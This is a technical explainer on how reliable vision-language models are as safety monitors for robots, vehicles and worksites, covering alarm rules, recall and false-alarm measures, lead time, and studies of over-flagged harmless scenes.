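# How reliable vision-language models are as safety monitors for physical systems

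## What a vision-language safety monitor does and the measures used to judge it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. A safety monitor is a component that watches a physical system, such as a robot, a vehicle or a factory floor, and raises an alarm or triggers a stop when it detects an apparent hazard. In a vision-language safety monitor, a camera supplies frames, a VLM answers a written prompt about whether the scene is dangerous, and other software turns the answer into an alarm. Most of the published evidence on how well this works comes from recorded or simulated video, and little comes from monitors running on real sites.

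In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues trained Flamingo, a VLM, to judge whether a robot had finished its task. The model received eight frames and a question of the form "Did the robot successfully…?", and answered yes or no. A few months later, *DoReMi* (2023) used a VLM to check conditions such as "no obstacles in front of the robot" while the robot was still carrying out a step. Each check took under a tenth of a second. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) used a statistical test to catch erratic movement and a VLM to look only for failures that left more time to react, such as a robot moving smoothly through actions that would never complete the job.

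### From camera to alarm

Suppose a household robot picks up a metal bowl and turns towards a microwave. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) name metal in a microwave as an error that such robots are prone to in *HomeSafe-Bench*. Their monitor, HD-Guard, includes every stage an alarm passes through.

While nothing looks wrong, HD-Guard takes one frame per second from the camera. A small VLM, MiniCPM-o 4.5, labels each frame green, yellow or red. As the bowl nears the microwave, the label might turn yellow, and the sampling rate then rises to five frames per second. HD-Guard also sends a short run of frames around that moment, called the window, to a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B. The larger model is prompted to identify the objects in view, then describe how they are moving, then judge whether physical rules make the outcome dangerous. It returns a one for a hazard or a zero for none. Meanwhile, the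 small model keeps labelling new frames, and a red label triggers a hardware stop and an alarm without waiting for the larger model. Latency is the time between capturing a frame and reaching a verdict on it, and the robot's arm keeps moving during that time. Pu and colleagues ran their tests on 438 simulated and AI-generated videos, so the results don't show how HD-Guard behaves in a real kitchen.

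When a monitor receives a fixed number of frames per call, spreading them over a longer period gives context and reduces false alarms, but it can miss the fast movement just before a crash. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) presents VLAlert, a dashcam monitor that adjusts the spacing between frames. Once a second, VLAlert uses eight frames to decide whether to stay silent, alert, or "observe", which postpones the warning while it collects more evidence. It spaces the frames widely after a decision to stay silent and closely after a decision to alert.

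The prompt matters because it is often the only definition of danger that the model receives. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on windows of 2 to 32 frames, with a prompt that defined safe, potentially unsafe and unsafe states. "Unsafe" meant contact, extreme proximity or a collision that the robot could no longer avoid. In half of the configurations, the model also received robot-state data, including the distance to obstacles. The prompt left out the distance at which a scene counted as unsafe, because stating it could have revealed the correct labels. That distance was 0.35 metres for one robot and 0.6 metres for another, so some of the errors in the study may be disagreements over what "extreme proximity" means.

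The alarm rule is the threshold and logic that turn model outputs into an alarm. The simplest rule takes the model's word as it stands. A more flexible one uses the probabilities behind the word. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, computes a score for each image:

S = log( P(HAZARD) / P(SAFE) )

The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of zero, it raises an alarm whenever HAZARD is more probable than the other answer. A higher threshold gives fewer alarms and more misses. Rules can also work over time. VLAlert goes directly from silence to an alert only when the probability of "alert" is very high, and a separate module condenses its second-by-second output into occasional warnings.

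A monitor's output goes either to a person, as when VLAlert alerts a driver, or to a machine, as when HD-Guard stops the robot. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, includes a safety layer between the control model and the robot. This layer either passes each proposed action through unchanged or replaces it with a refusal.

### How a VLM differs from older safety equipment

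A light curtain is a row of infrared beams in front of a machine, and a laser scanner serves much the same purpose by sweeping an area. Anything that interrupts the light, whether a hand or a cardboard box, stops the machine. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, lists both devices among the standard safeguards for industrial robots. It also describes installations that slow the robot when a worker enters an outer zone and stop it when the worker comes closer.

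The strength of these devices is their known response time. For mechanical presses, OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* calculates the minimum distance between the light curtain and the danger point by multiplying the press's stopping time by a standard hand speed of 63 inches per second. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs at least 12.6 inches, about 32 centimetres. A fuller version of the formula adds the response times of the sensor and the control system to the stopping time. A VLM that took one second to respond would therefore add 1.6 metres to the safe distance, a serious handicap for guarding a press.

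An object detector is a network trained to find a fixed list of things in an image, such as workers, helmets and excavators. Zhou describes the usual system on construction sites, which detects the worker and the machine, estimates the distance between them and applies a hand-written rule. People have to label site images for every detector, design every rule and calibrate every threshold to the camera. But when something goes wrong, an engineer can check the detection, the distance and the rule separately. A VLM gives a single answer, and a wrong one may come from a missed worker, a misjudged distance or a learned association between excavators and danger.

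People still want to use VLMs because it is hard to list every hazard in advance. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *General Hazard Detection*, point out that the same act can be safe or dangerous depending on context. Standing beneath a machine, for example, becomes dangerous once the machine is operating. They express hazards as written rules and ask a VLM to mark each rule as complied with, violated or not applicable. Their dataset pairs 3,006 images of traffic, construction sites and warehouses with rules taken from safety regulations. In principle, a site manager could add a hazard by writing a new rule, without training a new detector. However, the dataset's rules are simpler than the regulations because Ng and colleagues removed clauses containing words such as "except" or "unless". Even so, they found that leading VLMs struggled with fine-grained, context-dependent judgements.

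A written rule still requires someone to have thought of the hazard, and the larger hope is that a VLM will recognise hazards nobody wrote down. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for obstacles would drive on, but the VLM can signal the car to take another route or turn round. Waymo presents this as an illustration, without error rates. It also leaves rapid reactions to a separate component that combines camera, lidar and radar, much as the 2024 robot monitor used the VLM only for slower failures.

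### Four settings

Most of the research falls into four settings, and the task differs in each. For robots, a typical task is to warn before the robot comes too close to an obstacle, which Farooq and colleagues test with recordings of TIAGo, a wheeled indoor robot. For vehicles, VLAlert is meant to warn a driver during the last five seconds before a collision. On factory and construction sites, Zhou's task is to judge whether a worker near an excavator is in danger from it or standing well clear.

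The fourth setting is the surveillance feed, from a fixed camera that overlooks a place and is not part of any machine there. One task is to flag a road collision as it develops. Wang and colleagues set aside 2,211 clips of this kind to test VLAlert on unfamiliar footage, but all of them are synthetic, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on real street cameras. A monitor on such a feed usually cannot brake a vehicle and can only send someone a message.

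### The basic measures

Take a test set of 100 clips. Ten of them contain one hazard event each, meaning one continuous occurrence of danger, counted once however many frames it fills. The other 90 are safe. A monitor produces these results:

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| No alarm | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of hazard events that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *miss rate* is the remainder, 20%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe clips that set off an alarm, 9 of 90, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that correspond to a real hazard, 8 of 17, or 47%. The *base rate* is the share of clips that contain a hazard, 10 of 100, or 10%.

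This monitor has a 10% false-alarm rate, yet more than half its alarms are false. Precision also falls as hazards become rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Some studies state the false-alarm rate per hour instead of per clip, so the figure means little without its unit, and the same is true of the other measures. VLAlert has a recall of 88.4% and a precision of 18.8%, but Wang and colleagues count recall by whole videos and precision by one-second steps, so the two cannot go into one table like the one above.

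Accuracy, the share of all clips that the monitor classifies correctly, is the most familiar measure and the most misleading here. The monitor in the table classifies 8 + 81 = 89 clips correctly. A program that always outputs "safe" would classify 90 correctly without catching a single hazard. If only one clip in a thousand showed a hazard, that program's accuracy would be 99.9%.

The same problem occurs in real evaluations. Of the 34,912 frames that Farooq and colleagues used, 24,996 are safe, so a monitor that always answered "safe" would be 71.6% accurate. They tested Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision in 96 configurations. The best accuracy was 73.37%, but recall on the unsafe frames never exceeded 1.06%, a failure that the accuracy figure alone would have hidden. These are small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger and newer ones may do better.

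*Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging the recall on hazards with the share of safe clips that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The monitor in the table scores (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%, while the program that always outputs "safe" scores 50%. A monitor that flags everything also scores 50%. In *HazardArena*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this when it worked from images alone, so its recall was 100% but its alarms did not distinguish unsafe scenes from safe ones. When it was also given a written description of the task, its recall was 86.7% and its false-alarm rate was 15.0%. Recall is therefore useful to a buyer only alongside the false-alarm rate.

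*Macro-averaged F1*, or macro-F1, serves a similar purpose. F1 combines precision P and recall R for one class of answers as 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores with equal weight for every class, however rare. In the table, F1 is 0.59 for hazards and 0.94 for safe clips, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.76. A constant answer of "safe" scores 0.47. On the frames that Farooq and colleagues used, the constant answer would score about 28%, and their best configuration reached 44.87%, so by this measure the best model did use some information from the video. The gain came largely from frames labelled potentially unsafe, and the model identified about half of those.

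*Zero-shot* testing means giving a model a task without first training it on examples of that task, as Farooq and colleagues did. Training can raise scores a great deal on familiar material. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a VLM on 52,598 records of robot attempts to judge whether each had succeeded, and it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by a single robot model. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 other VLM-based judges on attempts from 14 sources, and the best averaged 77%. Most of the general-purpose models in *FailBench* outperformed those specially trained to detect robot failures. A high score after training is therefore good evidence that a model can judge attempts by the robot and cameras in the test, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for others.

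*Hallucination* means that a model's output describes something the image does not contain. Zhou notes that the invented object is often one that usually appears alongside what the image shows. On a building site, a model might invent a worker beside an unattended excavator, which would cause a false alarm. It might also miss a real hazard because it invented a guardrail along an open edge.

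## Setting the requirement: hazards, response and time available

A site can't count a monitor's misses and false alarms until it has decided what qualifies as a hazard and what an alarm should trigger. It should therefore write down its requirement before it runs any test. The requirement should list the hazards, what each alarm triggers, who responds, how long the response takes, and the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm.

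Suppose a warehouse has 20 cameras and two real hazard events per day, and a VLM gives one verdict on each camera's footage per 3-second window. That makes 28,800 windows per camera per day and 576,000 in all. These figures are illustrative, but on most sites nearly all the footage will show safe conditions.

### The hazard list

A hazard entry such as "unsafe use of equipment" is too vague to test, because two people could label the same clip differently. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other agents that act in physical settings, has more usable entries, such as one for switching on a microwave with a metal object inside. It lists the action, the objects (such as spoons, cups and forks), the properties that make the action hazardous (material and location) and a severity grade of "Severe". The benchmark grades a sponge in the microwave "High" and a microwave door left open "Low".

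A monitor that noticed every open door but missed every fork could still have high recall if the test set were mostly open doors. It is therefore safer to set a separate recall target for each grade, and for any single hazard that could kill someone.

The list should also say when each check applies. Leaving a microwave running becomes a hazard only once the robot has moved on to something else, so *CAPSafe* tests for it in whole plans rather than single actions. Similarly, a monitor that receives three seconds of video at a time may flag an open door that someone is about to close.

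No list of hazards will be complete. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider it infeasible to write down every hazard that depends on context. Some depend on facts that the image doesn't show. For example, switching off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. To catch this hazard, a site has to give the monitor the maintenance schedule. The site can also prompt the VLM to report anything else that looks dangerous, but it can't measure recall for those extra reports without a defined set of events, so it shouldn't rely on them to reduce its risk.

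### Hazards of distance and hazards of meaning

Some hazards involve distance or contact, such as a forklift about to hit a rack. Laser scanners measure distance directly, and bumpers register contact. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) note in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* that robot safety standards rely mainly on local sensing and control. The standard safeguards include limits on speed and force, monitoring the distance to people, and protective stops, which halt a machine automatically. A VLM has to infer from images what the sensors behind these safeguards measure.

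Even a simple calculation from laser readings can prevent many collisions. Peña-Narvaez, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive vision-language monitoring for proactive safety in robot task execution*, tried one on a simulated robot that shared a house with a walking person. The program subtracted a safety distance of 0.5 metres from the distance to the nearest object ahead, then divided by the closing speed. If the resulting time was under one second, the robot cancelled its movement and backed up. The robot completed 18 of 27 trials with a person on a collision course, and all 30 safe trials without needless interruptions. With their VLM monitor, it completed 89% of trials, but only about 80% of those trials had a person on a collision course, and the robot could also replan its route, so the results aren't directly comparable. Anyone proposing a VLM for this job should test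 it against such a calculation under the same conditions.

Other hazards depend on what things are and how people use them. A laser scanner can't distinguish a metal cup from a plastic one on its way to the microwave. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives the example of a cup that a robot must move differently near electronics when it is full. In its experiments, a filter built on rules like this constrained a robot arm differently for a cup of water than for a dry sponge, and blocked a metal cup from going into a microwave. The filter can protect only against hazards that its rules cover.

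Sinha and colleagues treat the two kinds of hazard as ends of a spectrum. Hazards closer to the semantic end depend more on context to judge, and usually leave more time between the mistake and the harm. A blanket left on a space heater may take a while to catch fire, so a slow model could still be useful.

A hand about to enter a press is harder to monitor. To predict that a worker will reach in, the monitor has to interpret posture and the stage of the job, with almost no time to do it. At the hand speed OSHA uses for presses, 1.6 metres per second, a hand covers half a metre in about 0.3 seconds. A VLM might usefully report a worker who keeps reaching round a guard, but a light curtain still has to stop the press.

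### What an alarm triggers and what errors cost

Guidance from the UK's workplace-safety regulator, HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, states that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. It cites the Milford Haven refinery, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before a major incident. The international standard on alarm systems, quoted in a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021), defines an alarm as a signal of a condition "requiring a timely response". A log entry for next week's meeting is not an alarm under this definition and should be shown on a separate screen.

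Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial control systems, recommends a record for each proposed alarm. It covers what happens if nobody acts, the cause, how to confirm it, the corrective action and the time the operator needs. Only then does the site assign a priority. For the warehouse, part of the response plan might look like this:

| Hazard | Alarm triggers | Who or what responds | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
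|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in the path of a driverless forklift | Protective stop | Forklift's brakes | Death or serious injury | Lost time, perhaps a dropped load |
| Worker walking towards a forklift's aisle | Slowdown | Forklift's speed control | Less time to stop if the worker enters | A few seconds |
| Pallet leaning over a walkway | Message | Shift supervisor | Injury if the pallet falls | A walk to the aisle |
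| Worker without a high-visibility vest | Log entry | Safety manager, weekly | The habit continues | An unnecessary reminder |

The response has to suit the hazard. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) separates hazards that a robot can avoid by changing its path from hazards in the task itself. A robot carrying a drink can go around a laptop instead of over it. If the task is to put a metal cup in a microwave, no path is safe and slowing down only delays the harm, so the robot must refuse the task. The VLM in this system selects from a fixed set of responses, which engineers can check in advance.

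Sometimes stopping is not enough, because the robot may have halted in someone's way. In simulations by Peña-Narvaez and colleagues, the robot stopped and then carried out a fallback action, such as waiting or moving back. Without the fallback, its success rate fell from 89% to 80%, though with 100 trials of each version the difference could be due to chance.

How readily the monitor should intervene depends on how harmful a missed hazard is compared with an unnecessary intervention. Peña-Narvaez and colleagues had the VLM rate risk on a five-step scale from "very improbable" to "very likely". They set the mobile robot to stop at the middle step, "neutral", because hitting a person can't be undone. For two robot arms sharing a workspace, where harmless close passes are common, they set the threshold at "likely". Across 668 logged verdicts on the arms, a threshold of "neutral" would have caused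 197 interventions, and a threshold of "likely" would have caused one.

A site can calculate the highest false-alarm rate it can allow from the number of needless stops it can accept. If the warehouse can accept ten a day, the monitor may cause a needless stop in at most about 1 in 57,600 windows.

### How much time a warning must give

Lead time is the time between a warning and the start of the harm. Farooq and colleagues calculate the minimum a robot needs as follows:

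required lead time = reaction time + braking time + margin

braking time = speed / deceleration

A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared takes 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.0 second to stop once it starts braking. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a margin of 0.5 seconds, the required lead time is 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.0 seconds. The robot travels 0.75 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.75 metres while braking. If a heavy load or a wet floor halved the deceleration, braking would take 2.0 seconds and the required lead time would rise to 3.0 seconds.

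The formula has no term for the model's latency. On a live site, the first sign of danger has to be visible earlier by that amount:

time needed from first visible sign = latency + required lead time

With a latency of 3 seconds, the robot needs 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0 seconds. If the danger becomes visible 3 seconds before a collision, the verdict arrives at the moment of impact, after the robot has travelled 4.5 metres. Without the latency, the robot would have had enough time for its 2-second response. Even the average latency of 1.14 seconds that Peña-Narvaez and colleagues measured for a cloud model would raise the requirement to about 3.1 seconds.

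The warehouse's 3-second windows add delay. If the danger appears just after one window closes, the model doesn't receive the footage until the next window fills 3 seconds later. With a 3-second latency, the worst case is therefore 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 seconds from first sign to harm. Overlapping the windows would shorten the wait but require more calls to the model.

A warning can also come too soon to be useful. A monitor that sounded its alarm all day would give advance warning of every accident. To avoid rewarding this, Farooq and colleagues accept a warning only if its lead time exceeds the minimum by no more than a set interval, which they varied from 1 to 5 seconds. With an interval of 3 seconds, the four possible outcomes for the example robot are:

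| Outcome | Definition | Lead time for the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | Before the accepted period | More than 5.0 s |
| Actionable | Within the accepted period | 2.0 to 5.0 s |
| Too late | Before the harm, but without time to respond | More than 0 but less than 2.0 s |
| Missed | No warning before the harm begins | None |

Alerting too early was the most common outcome in the tests. However, the period in which an alert counts as timely should depend on the response. If a supervisor needs two minutes to read a message and walk to the aisle, the required lead time is two minutes, and it makes little sense to allow only a few seconds beyond that. Messaging the supervisor is fast enough for a leaning pallet but not for a moving forklift.

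The test clips must also end early enough to test the required warning time. TouchSafeBench, a simulated benchmark by Wang, Xu and Huang, tests whether a VLM can warn of a collision between a robot and a person, using clips that end 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact. A model could answer correctly on every clip and still warn too late for a robot that needs 2.0 seconds of warning.

### Advising or carrying the safety function

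A safety function is a protective action that a site relies on to keep risk acceptable, such as a light curtain stopping a press. A VLM can provide advice alongside protections that work without it, or it can perform the safety function itself.

The main argument for limiting a vision-language model to an advisory role is that its errors are hard to bound. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI perception is probabilistic, while industrial standards require deterministic behaviour. Google DeepMind (2026) tells users of its robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, not to use it for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. If an advisory monitor misses a hazard, the existing protections still work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*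 compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but block accidents when layered together.

The argument for giving a VLM the safety function is strongest where no other sensor can recognise the hazard and a person would respond too slowly. NVIDIA also makes a commercial argument for Halos, its safety platform for robots. Driverless forklifts often slow to a crawl inside trailers because their sensors misclassify cargo and walls as obstacles. In NVIDIA's design, cameras around the loading area check for people. The system mutes the forklift's onboard protection while the area is clear, and restores it when a worker enters or when steam or poor light degrades the camera image. It also discards outdated detections.

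That design supports using AI cameras in a safety function, but the system detects and tracks objects and doesn't rely on a VLM's output. The design makes a miss more dangerous, because an undetected worker would face a forklift whose own protection is switched off. A VLM avoids this danger if it can trigger a stop but never cancel another device's stop. A needless stop can still cause harm, for example when a vehicle brakes hard in traffic.

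ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. Huang and colleagues take an intermediate approach, using a language model to translate written safety regulations into fixed checks that a computer can run. These checks are predictable, but they will still receive incorrect input if the camera system fails to detect a worker.

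A monitor described as advisory can still be part of the safety function. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers hazardous plants where the site operator relies on a person's response to an alarm to prevent a major accident. Such alarms need more administration and documentation than ordinary ones. If a site would not be acceptably safe with the VLM switched off, the VLM is part of the safety function, even if it only sends messages. In the warehouse, the forklifts' scanners should therefore keep control of the protective stop, while the VLM reports leaning pallets and requests slowdowns.

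## Testing for false alarms and hazards that are not there

The warehouse described earlier can accept ten needless stops a day. With 20 cameras running around the clock, that is an average of one per camera every 48 hours. A site has to count a monitor's false alarms to find out whether it stays within such a limit. The site should also find out what causes them, because different causes need different remedies.

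### Three kinds of false alarm

Some false alarms occur because the model reports an object or event that isn't there, such as a person lying in an empty aisle. In others, the model correctly describes a harmless scene, such as a worker walking past a parked forklift, but rates it as dangerous. A model may also treat something as hazardous only because it is unusual, such as an office chair among the pallets. Better image recognition might prevent the first kind of error, but it wouldn't help with the other two because the model has already recognised what is in the scene.

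Published figures depend on how researchers distinguish these errors. *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues, 2026) counts a reported hazard as a hallucination if the image shows none of the signs that the hazard requires. A report of a fall risk on fully guarded scaffolding would count, even though the scaffolding is real. By this definition, 55% of the hazards that GPT-4V reported in 260 construction images were hallucinations, and these made up nearly all of its false reports.

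In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) ask instead whether the model misread the image or exaggerated the risk of something it had identified correctly. They attribute 88% to 98% of each model's false alarms to exaggeration, and would probably classify the scaffolding report that way too. Much of the two studies' apparent disagreement about whether models invent hazards or read too much into real scenes may come from their different definitions.

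### Harmless scenes that look dangerous

Choi and colleagues built VERI, a benchmark of 100 pairs of images. Each pair shows an emergency and a safe scene that closely resembles it, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a class practising on a mannequin. They generated the images with GPT-4o and revised them until three evaluators agreed on every one. They then asked 17 VLMs whether each situation appeared dangerous or safe.

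The models flagged 70% to 100% of the emergencies, but they also flagged 31% to 96% of the safe scenes. Because VERI has 100 images of each kind, the results for individual models are easy to compare:

| Model | Emergencies flagged (of 100) | Safe scenes flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 89 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90 | 48 |
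| InternVL3-2B | 95 | 55 |
| InternVL3-8B | 80 | 31 |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 54 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 66 |

The false-alarm counts come from the final supplement to *Better Safe Than Sorry?*. A preprint gives lower rates, between 38% and 42%, for the three commercial models at the bottom of the table, but those rates conflict with its precision and recall figures. Across all 17 models, 61% of verdicts on safe scenes were false alarms.

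Using a larger model does not reliably reduce false alarms. They fell steadily with size among the Qwen models, but the mid-sized InternVL3 model had fewer than the smaller or larger one. In every size group, about 90% of false alarms came from over-reading context. Larger models did give better advice on how to respond to a real emergency, so a larger model may give more convincing instructions without being better at judging whether they are needed.

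The models' explanations show how they over-read scenes. For a scene of people harvesting carrots, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's explanation cited the lack of gloves and goggles, while LLaVA-Next-7B's cited the risk that the soil might collapse and bury a man. Missing gloves are arguably a small risk, and the question did not define "dangerous", so some of these errors reflect a vague prompt. That vagueness less easily explains the warning about collapsing soil.

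All 17 models failed on seven of the safe scenes, mainly because they misread the image. They mistook a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen and a flood on a poster for real events, ketchup for blood, and training mannequins for people in danger. Workplaces also have accident-prevention posters, video screens and first-aid dummies, so a site's own test should include them.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) separates recognition from judgement more directly. Its tests include 60 pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe. For each image, the model answers one question about what the image shows and another about whether it is safe. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered the first question correctly for both images in 51 pairs, but judged the safety of both correctly in only 28. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 48 and 15. A test that checks only whether a monitor can name the objects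 in view would therefore greatly overstate the monitor's reliability.

Choi and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told four of the models to choose "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk. The models raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies.

The supplement also tests different alarm thresholds on three models. At the threshold with the highest F1, InternVL3-8B had a precision of 78% and a recall of 63%, which implies about 18 false alarms and 37 misses on VERI. Phi-3.5-Vision had about 24 false alarms and 29 misses. The supplement's figures imply more misses than false alarms, although it concludes that false alarms still dominate. They do support its broader conclusion that changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

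The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen emergency receives a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe scene. Guessing gives 0.5, and these two models reached about 0.73. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.50, which is hard to reconcile with the table above. InternVL3-8B's best F1 in the threshold test, 0.70, was also below the 0.76 from its ordinary answers. The test may therefore have used different probabilities from those that produced the ordinary answers, and a site should run its own threshold test on the exact output that will trigger its alarms.

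Generated images could contain oddities that confuse a model, so Choi and colleagues also collected 25 pairs of real photographs. Four models flagged 88% to 100% of the emergencies and, judging by their precision, 11 to 19 of the 25 safe photographs. Nothing in this small sample suggests that false alarms are limited to synthetic images. The problem also seems to affect newer models. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, models with higher recall also tended to raise more false alarms.

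### Objects that usually appear together

A model may report hazards that are not there because it has learned to associate certain combinations of objects with danger. Zhou tested this on the task of judging whether an excavator endangers a worker. If the model responds mainly to the presence of both, moving the worker should make little difference to its answer.

Zhou removed every worker from photographs of real sites, then pasted the same cut-out worker into two copies of each scene, near the excavator in one and far from it in the other. Both positions were on roughly the same band of ground so that the worker would appear to be at the same depth. This produced 355 pairs of images that differed only in the worker's position. The emptied scenes provided a further comparison. The prompt asked whether "the visible worker" was inside the excavator's operating zone or close enough to it to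 be at risk.

The table shows the share of scenes each model flagged and its average score. The score, defined earlier, compares the probabilities of HAZARD and SAFE, and a score above zero counts as an alarm.

| Scene | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: flagged | Average score | InternVL3.5-8B: flagged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11% | −0.79 | 100% | 4.77 |
| Worker far away | 76% | 0.69 | 100% | 8.03 |
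| Worker near | 85% | 1.31 | 100% | 9.06 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's average score by 1.48, enough to take it from safe to hazardous. Moving that worker into the danger zone added only 0.62. The worker's presence affected the score 2.4 times as much as the worker's position did, and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. Qwen flagged 66% of scenes even in the quarter where the workers were farthest away.

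Zhou expresses the score as:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 0 for a distant worker and 1 for a near one, b is the average score with a distant worker, Δ is the average effect of moving the worker closer, and ε is the variation between scenes. The model clears a distant worker only if b + ε is below zero. For InternVL, b was about 8 and Δ about 1, so the worker's position could not change the answer.

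The models' internal activity contained better information than their answers. Zhou trained a simple classifier to read the worker's position from this activity and tested it on scenes not used in training. It distinguished near from far with an AUC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own scores. In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms, similar classifiers correctly detected the worker, the excavator and the distance between them, so sharper images would probably not have prevented those 154 errors.

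This explanation is less certain for ordinary photographs. In 140 unedited site images, each showing a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 hazardous scenes and 62 of the 70 safe ones. But the classifier that had worked on the edited images performed close to chance on these, with an AUC of 0.52. On a real site with several workers and partly hidden machines, the model may fail to represent the distance as well as fail to use it.

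The same doubt applies to Zhou's best correction, which adjusted Qwen's internal activity whenever the classifier indicated a distant worker. At a recall of 77.5%, it raised the share of distant workers correctly cleared from 35.5% to 57.5%. It made no difference to InternVL's answers. A more practical option, which Zhou also recommends, is to measure the distance separately and use it to control the VLM's verdict.

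The cause of these associations is less certain. Choi and colleagues suggest that training data mostly pairs dangerous-looking objects with real danger, and that safety training may penalize misses more than false alarms. Neither study tests these causes. The prompt can also contribute. InternVL flagged every emptied scene when asked about "the visible worker", so a site should check how its monitor responds when the object named in the prompt is absent.

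### Unusual but harmless scenes

*Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as something that could realistically cause immediate harm in normal use, and an anomaly as something that clearly violates expectations for the place. A scene can be either, both or neither. If a monitor mistakes someone's red costume for blood at an emergency scene, for example, the error might draw attention away from a real danger.

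One study tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 610 generated images: 213 safe, 113 anomalous, 111 hazardous and 173 both anomalous and hazardous. The models had to label hazards and anomalies separately. They found most of the hazards but often reported ones that weren't there. With instructions alone, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 95% and a precision of 69%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised its precision to 80% but lowered its recall to 90%. These precision figures combine false alarms on unusual and ordinary scenes, so they don't show how much of the error occurred because a scene was unusual.

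Indukuri and colleagues then tried their prompt on VERI, counting "anomalous but not hazardous" as safe. Without worked examples, it was significantly more accurate overall than the original dangerous-or-safe question. With worked examples, it performed poorly on VERI, even though the examples had helped on the researchers' own images. The successful prompt also defined a hazard and stated that normal activities in a suitable place are safe, so the improvement may come from those definitions as much as from the separate anomaly label. The definitions and the label are both easy to add, but a site should test them on its own footage because a prompt that works on one set of images may fail on another.

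### Requiring evidence for each hazard

Orooje and colleagues went further and made the model check each hazard against a list of visible conditions. Their system searches a library of 1,040 annotated construction images for the five most similar to the new one. GPT-4V then receives the checklist and the annotations for those five images. It may report a hazard only if it finds an unsafe behaviour, an unsafe physical condition and a failed or missing control. For a fall, these could be a worker close to an edge, unstable footing and no barrier.

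They compared the parts of the system on the same 260 test images:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Hallucinated share of reported hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 45.1% | 65.8% | 55.0% |
| Structured prompt | 61.2% | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| Second check of the first answer | 75.8% | 70.6% | 18.5% |
| Checklist only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 8.1% |
| Similar images only | 95.0% | 89.8% | 4.3% |
| Similar images and checklist | 98.7% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
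| Full system with written report | 93.9% | 89.6% | 6.1% |

Recall also rose, so the gains did not come from missing more real hazards. The full system also reduced hallucinations in four other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the rate fell from 44.9% to 4.8%. However, as the last row shows, the system introduced new unsupported hazards when it looked up safety regulations and wrote a report after the checks.

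The full system took an average of 3.6 seconds per image, compared with 2.1 seconds for the open question, and used more than three times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Recall fell from 94% on clear images to 77% on images with motion blur or poor focus, partly because the model could not confirm every condition. The checklist's design can also exclude real hazards. For example, it might rule out a pallet leaning over an empty walkway because nobody in the image is behaving unsafely.

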